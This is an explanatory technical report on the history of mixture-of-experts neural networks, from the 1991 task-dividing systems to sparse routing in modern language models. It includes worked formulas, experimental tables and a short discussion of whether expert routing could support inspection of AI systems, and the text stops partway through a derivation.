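# Mixture of experts from 1991 to sparse transformers: from dividing tasks to saving computation

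## What a mixture of experts is, and what legible division would require

A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router, which scores the experts for each input to determine how much each contributes to the output. Older papers call the router a gating network. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced the design as a way to divide a task. Each expert learned to handle some of the training cases, and the system divided a vowel-recognition problem into subtasks that very simple networks could solve.

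Large language models now use the same two parts for a different reason. If only a few experts run on each input, a developer can store far more in a model than it uses on any single input. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model (one that people can download and run themselves) at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts.

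The two purposes differ in how much computation an extra expert adds. Li (2026) explains in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that all the experts in the 1991 design normally run on every input, so doubling their number roughly doubles the computation. In return, the designer gets a division of labour. In the modern design, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many experts run, and hardly at all on how many exist. The experts may still divide the work between them, but the method can be worthwhile even if no one can tell how they do it.

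### Where the experts sit in a language model

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying simple non-linear functions. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it multiplies and adds with, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. An ordinary network, called dense, uses every parameter for every input, so a dense network twice the size takes about twice as much computation to run.

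Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state, which is several thousand numbers long in a large model. The hidden state starts out the same for every occurrence of a token, and the model's layers then change it based on the context. Halfway through the layers, "bank" has a different hidden state in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans.

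Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks many similar layers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 61. Each layer has two main blocks, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block that then works on each token's hidden state separately. The feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The layer adds the result to the hidden state the block started from. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the feed-forward blocks typically hold a large part of a model's parameters.

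A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single feed-forward block with several, each with its own weights. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the longer list inside each block has 16,384, a block's two matrices hold 2 × 4,096 × 16,384 parameters, or about 134 million. A layer with eight such blocks that runs two of them on each token stores 1.07 billion parameters but uses only 268 million for each token. The router, which chooses the two blocks, adds only 32,768 parameters, or 4,096 per expert.

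This is why descriptions of such models give two sizes. Total parameters are all the weights the model stores, and active parameters are the ones it uses on any one token. The figures below come from Li, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Model (developer) | Total | Active | Active share | Routed experts per layer | Run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B (Mistral AI) | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% | 8 | 2 |
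| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 256 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 128 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 128 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 8 |

Models from 2026 fall in the same range. Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Tencent's Hy4 as 770B-A49B, meaning that it has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion per token.

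Mixtral 8×7B has 256 experts of about 176 million parameters each, although its name suggests eight models of seven billion, perhaps each with its own subject. Each of its 32 layers has its own router and its own eight experts, and the third expert in one layer has no built-in connection to the third expert in the next. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 15,000 experts across all its layers. The size of Mixtral's experts can be worked out from its 46.7 billion total parameters and 12.9 billion active ones. Li's rule of thumb is that active parameters are roughly the parts that always run, plus the routed experts multiplied by the fraction of them that the router picks, which is 2/8 for Mixtral. If the always-on parts have A parameters and the experts E, then A + E = 46.7 billion and A + E/4 = 12.9 billion, which puts about 45 billion in the experts and 1.6 billion everywhere else.

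### The formula that both uses share

Old and new mixtures compute their output in the same way:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives to that expert for this input. In a transformer, x is the token's hidden state.

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes the usual way to compute the weights. The router has one list of numbers for each expert. It scores the expert by multiplying that list with x, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum over all experts. Modern models add top-k routing, which keeps the k experts with the highest scores, sets the other experts' weights to zero and does not run them.

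Take a toy hidden state of two numbers, x = (2, 1), with four experts of which two run.

| Expert | Router's list | Score | Weight if all four run | Weight if the top two run | Output in the top-two case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | none |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | 0 | none |

The output is 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10) = (7.3, 2.7). The layer adds this to x and passes on (9.3, 3.7). Li rescales the weights of the chosen experts to add up to one, as the table does, but Fedus and colleagues leave them at 0.64 and 0.24, which would make the output (6.4, 2.4).

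The formula has survived, but y now stands for a different kind of output. In the early work, as Fedus and colleagues note, each expert was an entire network. Its output was an answer, which a researcher could compare with the correct vowel. In a transformer, an expert's output is a change to a hidden state partway through the model. The layer blends that change with those of the other chosen experts, and dozens of later layers may work on the result before the model produces a word, so nobody can mark an expert's output right or wrong on its own.

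### Why people expect a readable division

Part of the expectation comes from the vocabulary. In ordinary life an expert is a person with a subject, so a model with 128 experts per layer sounds as if each expert should have a subject that people could name. A more serious reason comes from AI safety. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many services with bounded tasks, such as translation or engineering design, instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. Boundaries between tasks would give people something to inspect. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would raise no concern by calling on services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to services for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning. An observer could notice that call without knowing how any of the services work inside.

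Drexler also cites a mixture of experts from 2017 as evidence that networks can divide labour without instruction. In that translation system, a router sent each sentence fragment to a few of thousands of small networks. The networks all had the same architecture but came to specialise in different aspects of syntax and meaning. One might therefore hope that a router's choices could serve as the record an observer would want.

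Drexler's text gives that step little support. Discussing the same translation system, he writes that developers can exploit specialised expertise "without seeking to establish clear domain boundaries that might support safety mechanisms". He expects the best partition to be soft. A module that translates chemistry textbooks, for example, would do better if it could draw on models trained on mathematics. Developers would draw the lines for efficiency, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part". He says only that one can construe the experts in a mixture as fine-grained "services", and he keeps the quotation marks. In another chapter he argues that AI systems get their structure from composing components, and that it is a mistake to start from a unitary system and ask how to partition it. A mixture trained all at once, on a single objective, looks much more like a partition. The case for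 inspecting services is strongest where people built each service for a purpose and tested it separately, and no one has done that for the experts in an ordinary language model.

### Four tests for a legible division

Researchers often report that experts specialise. Specialisation here means any systematic difference in when experts run or what they compute, whether or not anyone can describe it. Most hopes for inspection depend on a stronger property, which this report calls legible task division. A legible division is nameable, stable, contained and separable. This is a working definition, not an established one, and a model can meet each part to a greater or lesser degree.

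A division is *nameable* if a short description of an expert, such as "contract law" or "Python code", predicts when the router will pick it. The prediction has to work on text nobody looked at while writing the description. Accuracy is a poor measure of this. In a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts for each token, the average expert receives one token in sixteen, so predicting that the router will never pick it would be right about 94% of the time. A good description matches most of the tokens that reach the expert and few of those that don't.

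It is *stable* if the same description of the role holds across genres and languages, and throughout a document. An expert that receives figures in company reports and adverbs in novels fails this test, even though each half of its role has a name. Further training is a hard case because, as Li points out, the data developers use to fine-tune a model after its main training can change how much text from each domain the experts receive. Li recommends measuring separately at each stage how far routing drifts and how much specialisation remains.

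The division is *contained* if the experts that go with a task are enough to do it. To check this, a researcher can let the router choose only among those experts and see whether the model can still do the task. A developer who wants to cut a small coding model out of a large general one needs the coding experts to pass this test. But the test leaves in place the attention blocks and everything else that always runs, which in some models includes a shared expert that processes every token regardless of the router's scores. The more work these parts do, the less a pass shows about the routed experts.

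Finally, it is *separable* if removing those experts harms the task and little else. Deleting a dangerous skill from a model requires this. So does using routing as a log of what the model is working on, because if other experts can also handle chemistry, the model could be working on chemistry even when the log shows no use of the chemistry experts.

Neither containment nor separability implies the other. If two groups of experts have each learned the same algebra, either group is enough for the task, so removing one does no harm. Conversely, a group may be necessary for algebra and for nothing else, yet the model may still need the experts that handle ordinary grammar to produce a solution.

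Experts can specialise without dividing the work into legible tasks. Suppose a router sent each token to an expert according to the token's last letter. The experts would differ systematically, a description of a few words would predict every choice, and the roles would hold in any document. But drafting a contract and solving an equation would each use nearly all of the experts, so the division would not follow any task that people care about.

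Li calls "mathematical expert" and "code expert" intuitive narratives, and writes that routing often reflects a combination of the token's form, syntax, position and language. Word clouds of what an expert most often receives are therefore weak evidence for such labels, and Li also asks for causal tests that intervene on the model. Watching the router can establish nameability and stability, but establishing containment and separability requires switching experts off.

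Li also doubts that the single expert is the right thing to name, and suggests that a group of experts across layers, or a pattern of experts that run together, may be easier to interpret. All four tests apply to groups as well. But it is much easier to find a match by chance among groups, because a router that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible choices in a single layer. A researcher who searches for a group that fits "mathematics" will probably find one, so the match is weak evidence until it holds on text that wasn't used in the search.

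## How the 1991 training objective made networks divide a task

A single network trained on several different subtasks often learns slowly and then does badly on new cases. Jacobs and colleagues attributed this to interference between the subtasks. Because all the subtasks use the same weights, a change that reduces the error on one can increase the error on another. Separate experts avoid this because, when the router gives a case to one expert and the answer is wrong, training adjusts only that expert and the router.

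*How to Learn Multiple Tasks* summarises studies of networks that learn two tasks one after the other. It reports that an ordinary network can avoid lasting interference and do about as well as a modular one if it masters the harder task first. Learning the easier task then does no permanent damage to its performance on the harder one. If the ordinary network learns the easier task first, it may do significantly worse.

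A system of separate experts also needs a way to decide which expert handles each case. This is simple if the designer knows the subtasks beforehand. Jacobs and colleagues wanted training to produce the division instead, and their main contribution was an error measure that makes this happen.

### Earlier systems

Hampshire and Waibel, in *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition*, assigned the subtasks by hand. They trained one expert on the speech of each of six Japanese announcers to tell the sounds b, d and g apart, then trained a router to combine the experts. The combined system identified 98.4% of the sounds correctly, compared with 95.9% for a single network trained on all six speakers. But it had 144,000 connections and the single network had about 6,200, so some of the gain may have come from size.

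Each expert was identified with one speaker from the start, but the router did not always select experts by speaker. *The Meta-Pi Network* reports that it relied on a single expert for fewer than 30% of utterances and mixed several for the rest, and that it had learned to group the speakers by gender. It never used the expert for one male announcer, MHT, even on MHT's own speech. The system still got 99.8% of MHT's sounds right by combining the experts for other men. Hampshire and Waibel's explanation is that MHT's expert worked well on MHT but poorly on the other five speakers, so the system gained nothing by using it. Knowing which speaker this expert was for therefore did not help predict when the router would use it.

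In Jacobs, Jordan and Barto's system, a router learned the allocation during training. The system received an image of one of nine objects in one of nine places and had to either identify the object (the "what" task) or locate it (the "where" task). Jacobs and colleagues point out that this system and Hampshire and Waibel's both used an error function that does not encourage experts to specialise. This did not harm Hampshire and Waibel's system, because they had already trained each expert separately on its own speaker.

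### From cooperation to competition

The problem is how training scores the experts. As before, Eᵢ is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the router's weight for it. If d is the correct output for one training case, the distance between it and the expert's output is ‖d − Eᵢ‖. For a single-number output, this is the size of the difference.

The earlier systems used what can be called the blended error:

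L = ‖d − Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ‖²

One possible training objective compares the correct output with the weighted blend of all the experts' outputs. Suppose the correct answer is 3, expert 1 gives 2, expert 2 gives 5, and the router weights them equally. The blend is 3.5, which is too high, so training lowers both outputs, even though this moves expert 1 further from the correct answer. If expert 2 had given 3 instead, the blend would have been 2.5 and training would have raised expert 1's output. Each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes the target for the rest. Jacobs and colleagues observe that this makes the experts "cooperate nicely" but tends to produce solutions that use many experts on every case. A transformer layer with experts also blends their outputs, so experts that run on the same token depend on each other in the same way.

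Earlier work had tried to get down to one active expert per case by adding penalties to the blended error. Jacobs and colleagues found it simpler to replace it with the expected error:

L = Σᵢ gᵢ‖d − Eᵢ‖²

This is the average squared error if the router picks one expert at random, using its weights as probabilities. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer alone. In the example, training raises expert 1's output and lowers expert 2's, and neither direction depends on the other expert's output. Training also shifts the router's weights towards any expert whose squared error is below the weighted average. The squared errors here are 1 and 4, with an average of 2.5, so expert 1 gains weight. Training on this error tends to assign each case to a single expert.

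The expected error has a weakness early in training. The push on an expert's output, meaning the direction and strength of the change that training makes, is the negative of the derivative of L:

push on Eᵢ = 2gᵢ(d − Eᵢ)

With equal weights, each expert's adjustment is proportional to its error, so the expert that fits a case best learns it slowest. This is a problem if that expert is meant to take over the case.

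The version that Jacobs and colleagues used in their experiments fixes this:

L = −log Σᵢ gᵢ exp(−½‖d − Eᵢ‖²)

L comes from a statistical model called a mixture of Gaussians. The model generates each correct answer by picking an expert at random, with probabilities given by the router's weights, and adding bell-shaped noise to that expert's output. Up to a constant, L is the negative logarithm of the probability of generating the correct answer this way, so reducing L makes the correct answer more probable.

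To find the push on an expert, call the sum S. The derivative of −log S is −1/S times the derivative of S. Only one term of S contains Eᵢ, and its derivative is gᵢ exp(−½‖d − Eᵢ‖²)(d − Eᵢ). This gives

push on Eᵢ = hᵢ(d − Eᵢ), where hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−½‖d − Eᵢ‖²) / S

The shares hᵢ add up to one. By Bayes' rule, hᵢ is the probability that expert i generated the answer, given both the input and the answer. The router's weight gᵢ is the probability that expert i will generate the answer, given only the input.

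In the example, the errors are 1 and 2. The exponentials are exp(−½) = 0.607 and exp(−2) = 0.135, and the equal router weights cancel. Expert 1's share is 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135), or about 0.82, and expert 2's is 0.18.

| Error used in training | Push on expert 1 (gives 2, should give 3) | Push on expert 2 (gives 5, should give 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected | +1 | −2 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | +0.82 | −0.36 |

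The better expert learns half as fast as the worse one under the expected error, but more than twice as fast under the mixture error. This reversal depends on the size of the errors. With equal router weights, each expert's update is proportional to its error times exp(−½ error²), which grows until the error reaches 1 and then shrinks. If both experts' errors are below 1, the worse one still learns faster. Jacobs and colleagues claim an advantage for the better expert only when every expert's error is above 1, which is common early in training.

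The router learns from the same shares. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, show that its score for expert i changes in proportion to hᵢ − gᵢ. In the example, this difference is 0.82 − 0.50 for expert 1, so its score goes up. The next time a similar case appears, expert 1 starts with more weight and a smaller error, so its share is larger. A small early advantage grows in this way until one expert handles such cases almost alone.

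Jacobs and colleagues present this way of dividing a task as close to clustering. Comparable clustering methods ordinarily describe each group of data by a fixed centre. Here a network replaces the centre, so the system groups cases together when one simple rule can produce their answers from their inputs. The error is lower when the experts can fit the groups well, whether or not people have a name for those groups.

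### Four vowels and a few straight lines

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on a small speech problem, telling apart four vowels in words spoken by 75 men, women and children. The data contained two numbers for each vowel, its first and second formants, which are the frequencies at which the speaker's vocal tract resonates most strongly. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, [i] and [I] (as in "heed" and "hid") and a pair that the paper writes as [a] and [A].

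Each expert could only separate cases with a straight line across a plot of the two formants. The comparison systems were ordinary networks with one middle layer of 6 or 12 units, which gave them about as many parameters as the mixtures. All the systems trained on 50 speakers until they reached the same average error, and the other 25 speakers were the test set. The results are averages over 25 runs of each system.

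| System | Correct on training speakers | Correct on new speakers | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 |
| Single network, 6 units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 |
| Single network, 12 units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data as the single networks. Doubling the number of experts shortened training slightly, while doubling the size of the single network lengthened it. Accuracy was identical because small shifts in the dividing lines did not change which cases the systems got wrong. The experiment therefore supports the claim that interference slows learning, but not that it harms performance on new cases.

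Jacobs and colleagues also plotted how the lines of eight experts moved during one run. At first the router weighted all the experts equally, and they all moved towards the best line for a single expert handling all four vowels. Then some experts began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and their paths separated. One expert ended up separating [i] from [I]. Two others moved to the best single line between [a] and [A], then split up to approximate a slightly curved boundary with two straight pieces. By the end, the router gave the other five experts no significant weight on any case.

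In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended with weights of effectively zero. Jacobs and colleagues considered this normal and wrote that the system "tends to use as few experts as it can". Developers of large language models treat a similar outcome as a failure called routing collapse, but in 1991 nobody relied on the extra experts for capacity. The problem needed two or three straight lines, and a researcher who started with eight experts could see from the idle ones that eight was too many.

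### The router's input shapes the division

In the four-vowel experiment, the router received the same two formants as the experts. A designer can also give the router a different input, and the choice of input strongly affected how the experts divided the task.

Jacobs and Jordan went back to the "what" and "where" tasks with the mixture error. They used three experts of different sizes, with 36, 18 and no units in the middle layer. The "where" task is easy enough on these images for an expert with no middle layer. In every run, that expert took the "where" task and one of the larger ones took the "what" task. The router's only input was a label saying which task to perform, so it could produce only two sets of weights, one for each task, and could divide the examples only by task. Training determined whether the two tasks used different experts, and which expert took each task.

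A second experiment in the same paper gave the router less helpful input. The system had to move a simulated two-joint robot arm along a path while the arm carried various payloads. The router received each payload's identity, such as "payload A", but not its mass. Training still assigned different experts to light, medium and heavy payloads. It divided the payloads by mass, as people would, because payloads of similar mass require similar control of the arm.

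Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, varied the router's input more systematically. They used 1,494 recordings of ten vowels from 75 speakers. The experts received only the two formants. The router received the formants in one version and information about the speaker in the others. Each single network received all the information the corresponding mixture had. The table gives the percentage of vowels each system got wrong.

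| Information besides the formants | Mixture, training data | Single network, training data | Mixture, new speakers | Single network, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.8 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| Which speaker | 4.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Man, woman or child | 13.0 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| Speaker's formant range | 11.6 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| Man, woman or child, and range | 5.6 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 16.1 |

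The mixtures did better on new speakers in every comparison, which the four-vowel experiment had not shown. The gap in the last row is large partly because Nowlan and Hinton trained that mixture in stages. They first created three experts from the categories man, woman and child, and then specialised copies of them by formant range. They found no good way to train a single network the same way.

Many experts again ended up idle, so the final mixture often used fewer than half of its original parameters. Nowlan and Hinton say this partly explains the good results on new speakers. One mixture started with almost 3,600 parameters, about three times as many as the single network it was compared with.

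When the router received only formants, the division followed tongue position. In every run, one expert handled all four front vowels, which speakers make with the highest part of the tongue towards the front of the mouth. The high back vowels and the low back vowels also tended to form groups, but several experts shared each group, and how they split it sometimes varied between runs.

When the router received the speaker's identity instead, the experts divided up speakers, roughly into men, women and children. Nowlan and Hinton give percentages for one typical run, which convert to these numbers of speakers:

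| Expert | Men (32) | Women (28) | Children (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Men" is a good name for expert 5, which has 27 of the 32 men and only five other speakers. "Women" and "children" are less accurate names for experts 8 and 9. Twelve of expert 8's 13 speakers are women, but it has fewer than half of the women in total. Expert 9 has 13 of the 15 children, but 8 of its 21 speakers are women. The other three experts have too few speakers to support a name.

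The router learned a grouping that overlaps with the everyday categories man, woman and child but works much better than they do. When Nowlan and Hinton gave the router those categories directly, the error on the training data was 13.0%, hardly better than with formants alone. With speaker identity instead, the error was 4.6%, using the same number of experts of the same size. Memorising individual speakers doesn't explain the difference, because the error was also low for speakers the system had never encountered. For each new speaker, the researchers chose an expert using three recorded vowels, and the error on that person's other recordings was 6.4%.

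### Trees of experts

The parts of a divided task may be worth dividing further, so Jordan and Jacobs arranged experts in a tree in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*. A router at the top weights the branches, a router on each branch weights the experts below it, and an expert's overall weight is the product of the weights along its path. Experts on the same branch tend to learn similar things early on, because the size of each training update depends on the share that their whole branch receives. They become more different later, so the tree usually makes coarse divisions before fine ones.

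The neatest division in this early work came from an experiment on 200 leaves from maples, oaks, poplars and birches, described by features such as length, number of lobes and colour. The system was not given the species labels. Each expert had to reproduce a leaf's description after compressing it into two units, so it could do well only on leaves that resembled one another. Training consistently gave each species its own expert, with maple and oak on one branch and poplar and birch on the other.

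The set-up favoured this result, because there were four experts for four species, and Jordan and Jacobs generated the leaves from a table in which the species differ clearly on several features. In *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) later found in small artificial networks that separate modules are not in general guaranteed to specialise. In their experiments, modules specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable.

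Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, then changed how the trees learn. EM, short for expectation-maximisation, is a statistical method for problems in which some of the data is missing. The missing data here is which expert generated each answer. If a researcher knew that, the problem would break up into easy pieces: fit each expert to its own cases, and fit the routers to predict which cases go where. EM uses probabilities in place of the missing labels and repeats two steps:

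1. With the current weights, compute every expert's share hᵢ of every training case.
2. Refit each expert to all the cases, counting each one in proportion to the expert's share of it, and refit the routers so that their weights come close to the shares.

A round of EM never makes the training answers less probable under the model, but repeated rounds can still converge to a local optimum rather than the best solution overall.

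Jordan and Jacobs tried this on a simulated robot arm with four joints, predicting each joint's acceleration from twelve numbers. They measured error relative to the error from always guessing the average. A tree of 16 linear experts reached an error of 0.10 in 35 passes through the data. An ordinary network took 5,500 passes to reach 0.09, averaged over runs and excluding the five in ten that never reached a reasonable error.

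The gap was much smaller when both systems updated their weights after every case instead of after a full pass. The tree then took 2 passes and reached a final error of 0.12, while the ordinary network took 63 passes and reached 0.08. A tree trained by plain gradient descent, the step-by-step method used for ordinary networks, needed 104 passes and reached only 0.15. On this problem, then, the tree learned quickly because of its fitting method, and dividing the task was not enough by itself.

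### Why people could read these divisions

These systems did well on the nameable test, because the short descriptions "separates [i] from [I]", "front vowels" and "oak" matched what the experts handled. Some of the evidence is weaker than the test requires, because Nowlan and Hinton worked out their groups from the same recordings used to train the system. The low error on new speakers suggests that the division carried over to them, but it does not show that the names still described what each expert handled.

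Within one trained system, a router that depends only on two formants will treat a given pair of values the same way whoever is speaking. Across training runs, the front vowels always went to a single expert, but the split of the back vowels could change. A researcher who retrained the system would therefore have to check which vowels each expert handled before reusing the old names for the experts.

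The early results were easy to interpret largely because the problems were small. Jacobs and colleagues used only two input numbers, so they could plot every case and every dividing line on one page, and they had only two or three experts to explain. The robot arm already had too many inputs for such a plot, and a transformer's router has thousands. For the arm, Jordan and Jacobs plotted how sharply each router in the tree divided the cases and how the error fell from level to level, but they did not describe the 16 experts' roles in words.

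The router also in effect made only one decision per case, whereas Mixtral's routers make 32 for every token, each among 28 possible pairs of experts. Nowlan and Hinton report that, after training, the router nearly always gave almost all of the weight to a single expert. That expert gave a complete answer, which no expert in a transformer does.

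## How running only a few experts became a way to save computation

The 1991 system divided tasks but did not save computation, because every expert ran on every case. Jacobs and colleagues measured learning time in passes through the data, which doesn't account for how many experts run in each pass. Their eight-expert system needed slightly fewer passes than their four-expert system, but each pass ran twice as many experts, so the larger system needed 93% more expert runs in total.

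Most of that work made little difference by the end of training, when the router gave nearly all the weight to one expert per case. In the mid-1990s Waterhouse and Robinson, in *Constructive Algorithms for Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts*, tried skipping it in trees of experts by ignoring any branch whose weight for the current case fell below a threshold. On a test problem with two interlocking spirals, a tree eight levels deep took more than 4,000 seconds of processor time without skipping and 155 seconds with it. High thresholds could make training unstable, however, because some parts of the tree then received too few cases to learn from reliably.

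### Splitting the data to shorten training

Collobert, Bengio and Bengio (2002), in *A Parallel Mixture of SVMs for Very Large Scale Problems*, used a mixture to handle more data. A support vector machine, or SVM, is a classifier that separates two classes by comparing new examples with examples from its training data. Its training time grows at least with the square of the number of training examples. If one SVM needs N² steps for N examples, then M SVMs that each train on N/M examples need M × (N/M)² = N²/M steps in total, so using 50 experts would reduce the number of steps to a fiftieth.

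In the conference version of the paper, Collobert and colleagues describe a simple training loop:

1. Split the examples at random into equal subsets and train one expert on each.
2. Keep the experts fixed and train the router on all the examples.
3. Reassign each example to the expert that the router weights most highly for it, unless that expert is full, in which case it goes to the next one with room.
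4. Retrain the experts on their new subsets and repeat.

They tested this on 100,000 examples from a forest data set, where the task was to tell one class from six others using 54 measurements.

| System | Error on new examples | Minutes on 1 processor | Minutes on 50 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SVM | 16.8% | 3,231 | not applicable |
| One ordinary neural network | 18.2% | 12 | not applicable |
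| SVM mixture, equal weights | 20.3% | 85 | 2 |
| 50 SVMs with a router | 9.3% | 237 | 73 |

Splitting the data made training much faster, but the accuracy depended on the router. The mixture's gain in accuracy was much smaller on a second problem, telling speech from silence, where its error was 7.3%, compared with 7.6% for a single SVM. On one processor, the mixture still trained about eight times as fast as the single SVM.

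The saving applied only to training, because the system still ran every expert and combined their outputs to classify a new example. But the reason for dividing the examples had changed. Jacobs and colleagues wanted to stop subtasks from interfering with each other, while Collobert and colleagues wanted each expert to have less to train on and judged the result by error and training time.

### Bengio's case for conditional computation

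In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) expected AI to need far larger models, partly because human-level understanding of the world requires a great deal of knowledge and partly because larger networks kept giving better results. To reduce the computation needed each time such a model runs, he proposed conditional computation, in which the input determines which parts of the network run.

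He modeled this on the decision tree, which classifies an example through a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer. A balanced tree with 1,024 end points takes ten yes-or-no questions to reach one of them. Each answer rules out half of the remaining end points, so doubling their number adds only one question.

Bengio wanted gates that could be open in many combinations, unlike a tree, which sends each input to exactly one end point. Trees generalise poorly to new combinations of features because each end point learns only from the examples that reach it. Ten gates that open independently can select 1,024 different computations, with each gate open in half of them, whereas ten gates of which exactly one is open can select only ten. A single gate is therefore less likely to correspond to a whole task, because the network can represent a task by a combination of gates.

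Training such gates was the main difficulty. If the experts produce final answers, a researcher can check which expert would have had the smallest error and train the router to prefer it. This doesn't work for gates in the middle of a network, because there are too many combinations to try. Bengio suggested making the gates partly random, so that combinations the network would otherwise never choose would sometimes run, which would help show whether they were useful. He also warned that rarely used parameters need more data, since each example trains only a few of them.

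Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, tested several kinds of random gate on images of handwritten digits. The network had 2,000 gated units, and training pushed each gate to be open for about 10% of images. The best version got 1.39% of new digits wrong, compared with 1.92% for a 200-unit network chosen to match the gated network's hypothetical running time.

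This network would have saved little computation even if the program had skipped every closed unit. Each image has 784 pixels, so running all 2,000 units takes about 1.57 million multiplications, and running a tenth of them takes 0.16 million. But the gating network uses another 1.11 million to select which units to run. The total is only about 19% fewer multiplications than running all the units with no gates. Each unit does too little work to justify its own gating decision, so conditional computation needed gates that controlled much larger pieces of the network.

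The general aim was to increase a model's capacity much faster than the computation needed for each example. Cho and Bengio expressed this as a ratio of capacity to computation in *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (2014). Capacity here means how much a model can store, which depends on its number of parameters.

### Mixtures as layers inside a network

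In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) put two mixtures inside one network. Each had its own router and four experts, and the second mixture received the blended output of the first. An image could therefore follow any of 4 × 4 = 16 paths, although the network contained only eight experts. The experts were small, each just one matrix multiplication followed by a step that set negative numbers to zero.

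The network had to identify handwritten digits that the researchers had shifted at random by up to four pixels in each direction. In the first layer, the router's average weights depended on where the digit was and hardly at all on which digit it was. The reverse was true in the second layer, where easily confused digits, such as 3 and 5, tended to go to the same expert.

Unlike the router in the 1991 "what" and "where" experiment, the routers here received no task label, and the network never had to report a digit's position. People could still describe in a word or two what each layer's router responded to. This was easier than it would be with ordinary language, because the researchers had varied position independently of the digit. When they applied the method to short speech sounds, with 4 experts in the first layer and 16 in the second, they found the division harder to interpret.

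The readable division of work among the experts did not make the network more accurate. With the largest experts, the mixture misclassified 1.42% of new digits, compared with 1.33% for a version with only one expert in the second layer and 1.30% for an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters. The mixture did worse than the single-expert version at two of the four sizes tested.

Eigen and colleagues' model did not save computation either, because every expert still ran. Fedus and colleagues note that blending all the experts takes the full amount of computation even when some experts are weighted close to zero. Eigen and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they would have to restrict the mixture to "the top few" experts to use only a small part of the model on each input.

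### The 2017 layer, step by step

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues built a layer with thousands of experts that ran only a few of them for each input. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote both this paper and the 1991 one.

The layer sat in a language model between two LSTM layers, which read text in order and carry a memory from each word to the next. At each word, the router and the experts received a list of 512 numbers from the LSTM layer below. Each expert was built like a transformer's feed-forward block, with a middle list of 1,024 numbers and about a million parameters. The layer processed each word in five steps:

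1. *Score the experts.* The router computes one score per expert from the input.
2. *Add noise.* It adds a random number to each score. The typical size of this number depends on the input and on a separate matrix of learned weights.
3. *Keep the top k.* It keeps the k highest scores and replaces the rest with minus infinity.
4. *Apply softmax.* The chosen experts share the whole weight, and the others get exactly zero, because e to the power of minus infinity is zero.
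5. *Run the chosen experts.* The layer blends their outputs and never computes the others.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Without noise, experts 1 and 2 would run. Adding random noise of −0.3, −0.2, +1.2 and +0.1 changes the scores to 1.7, 0.8, 1.2 and −0.9, so experts 1 and 3 run instead. Softmax gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

The whole model trains together by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Because g₁ and g₃ add up to one, the effect of expert 1's score s₁ on the layer's output y has a simple form:

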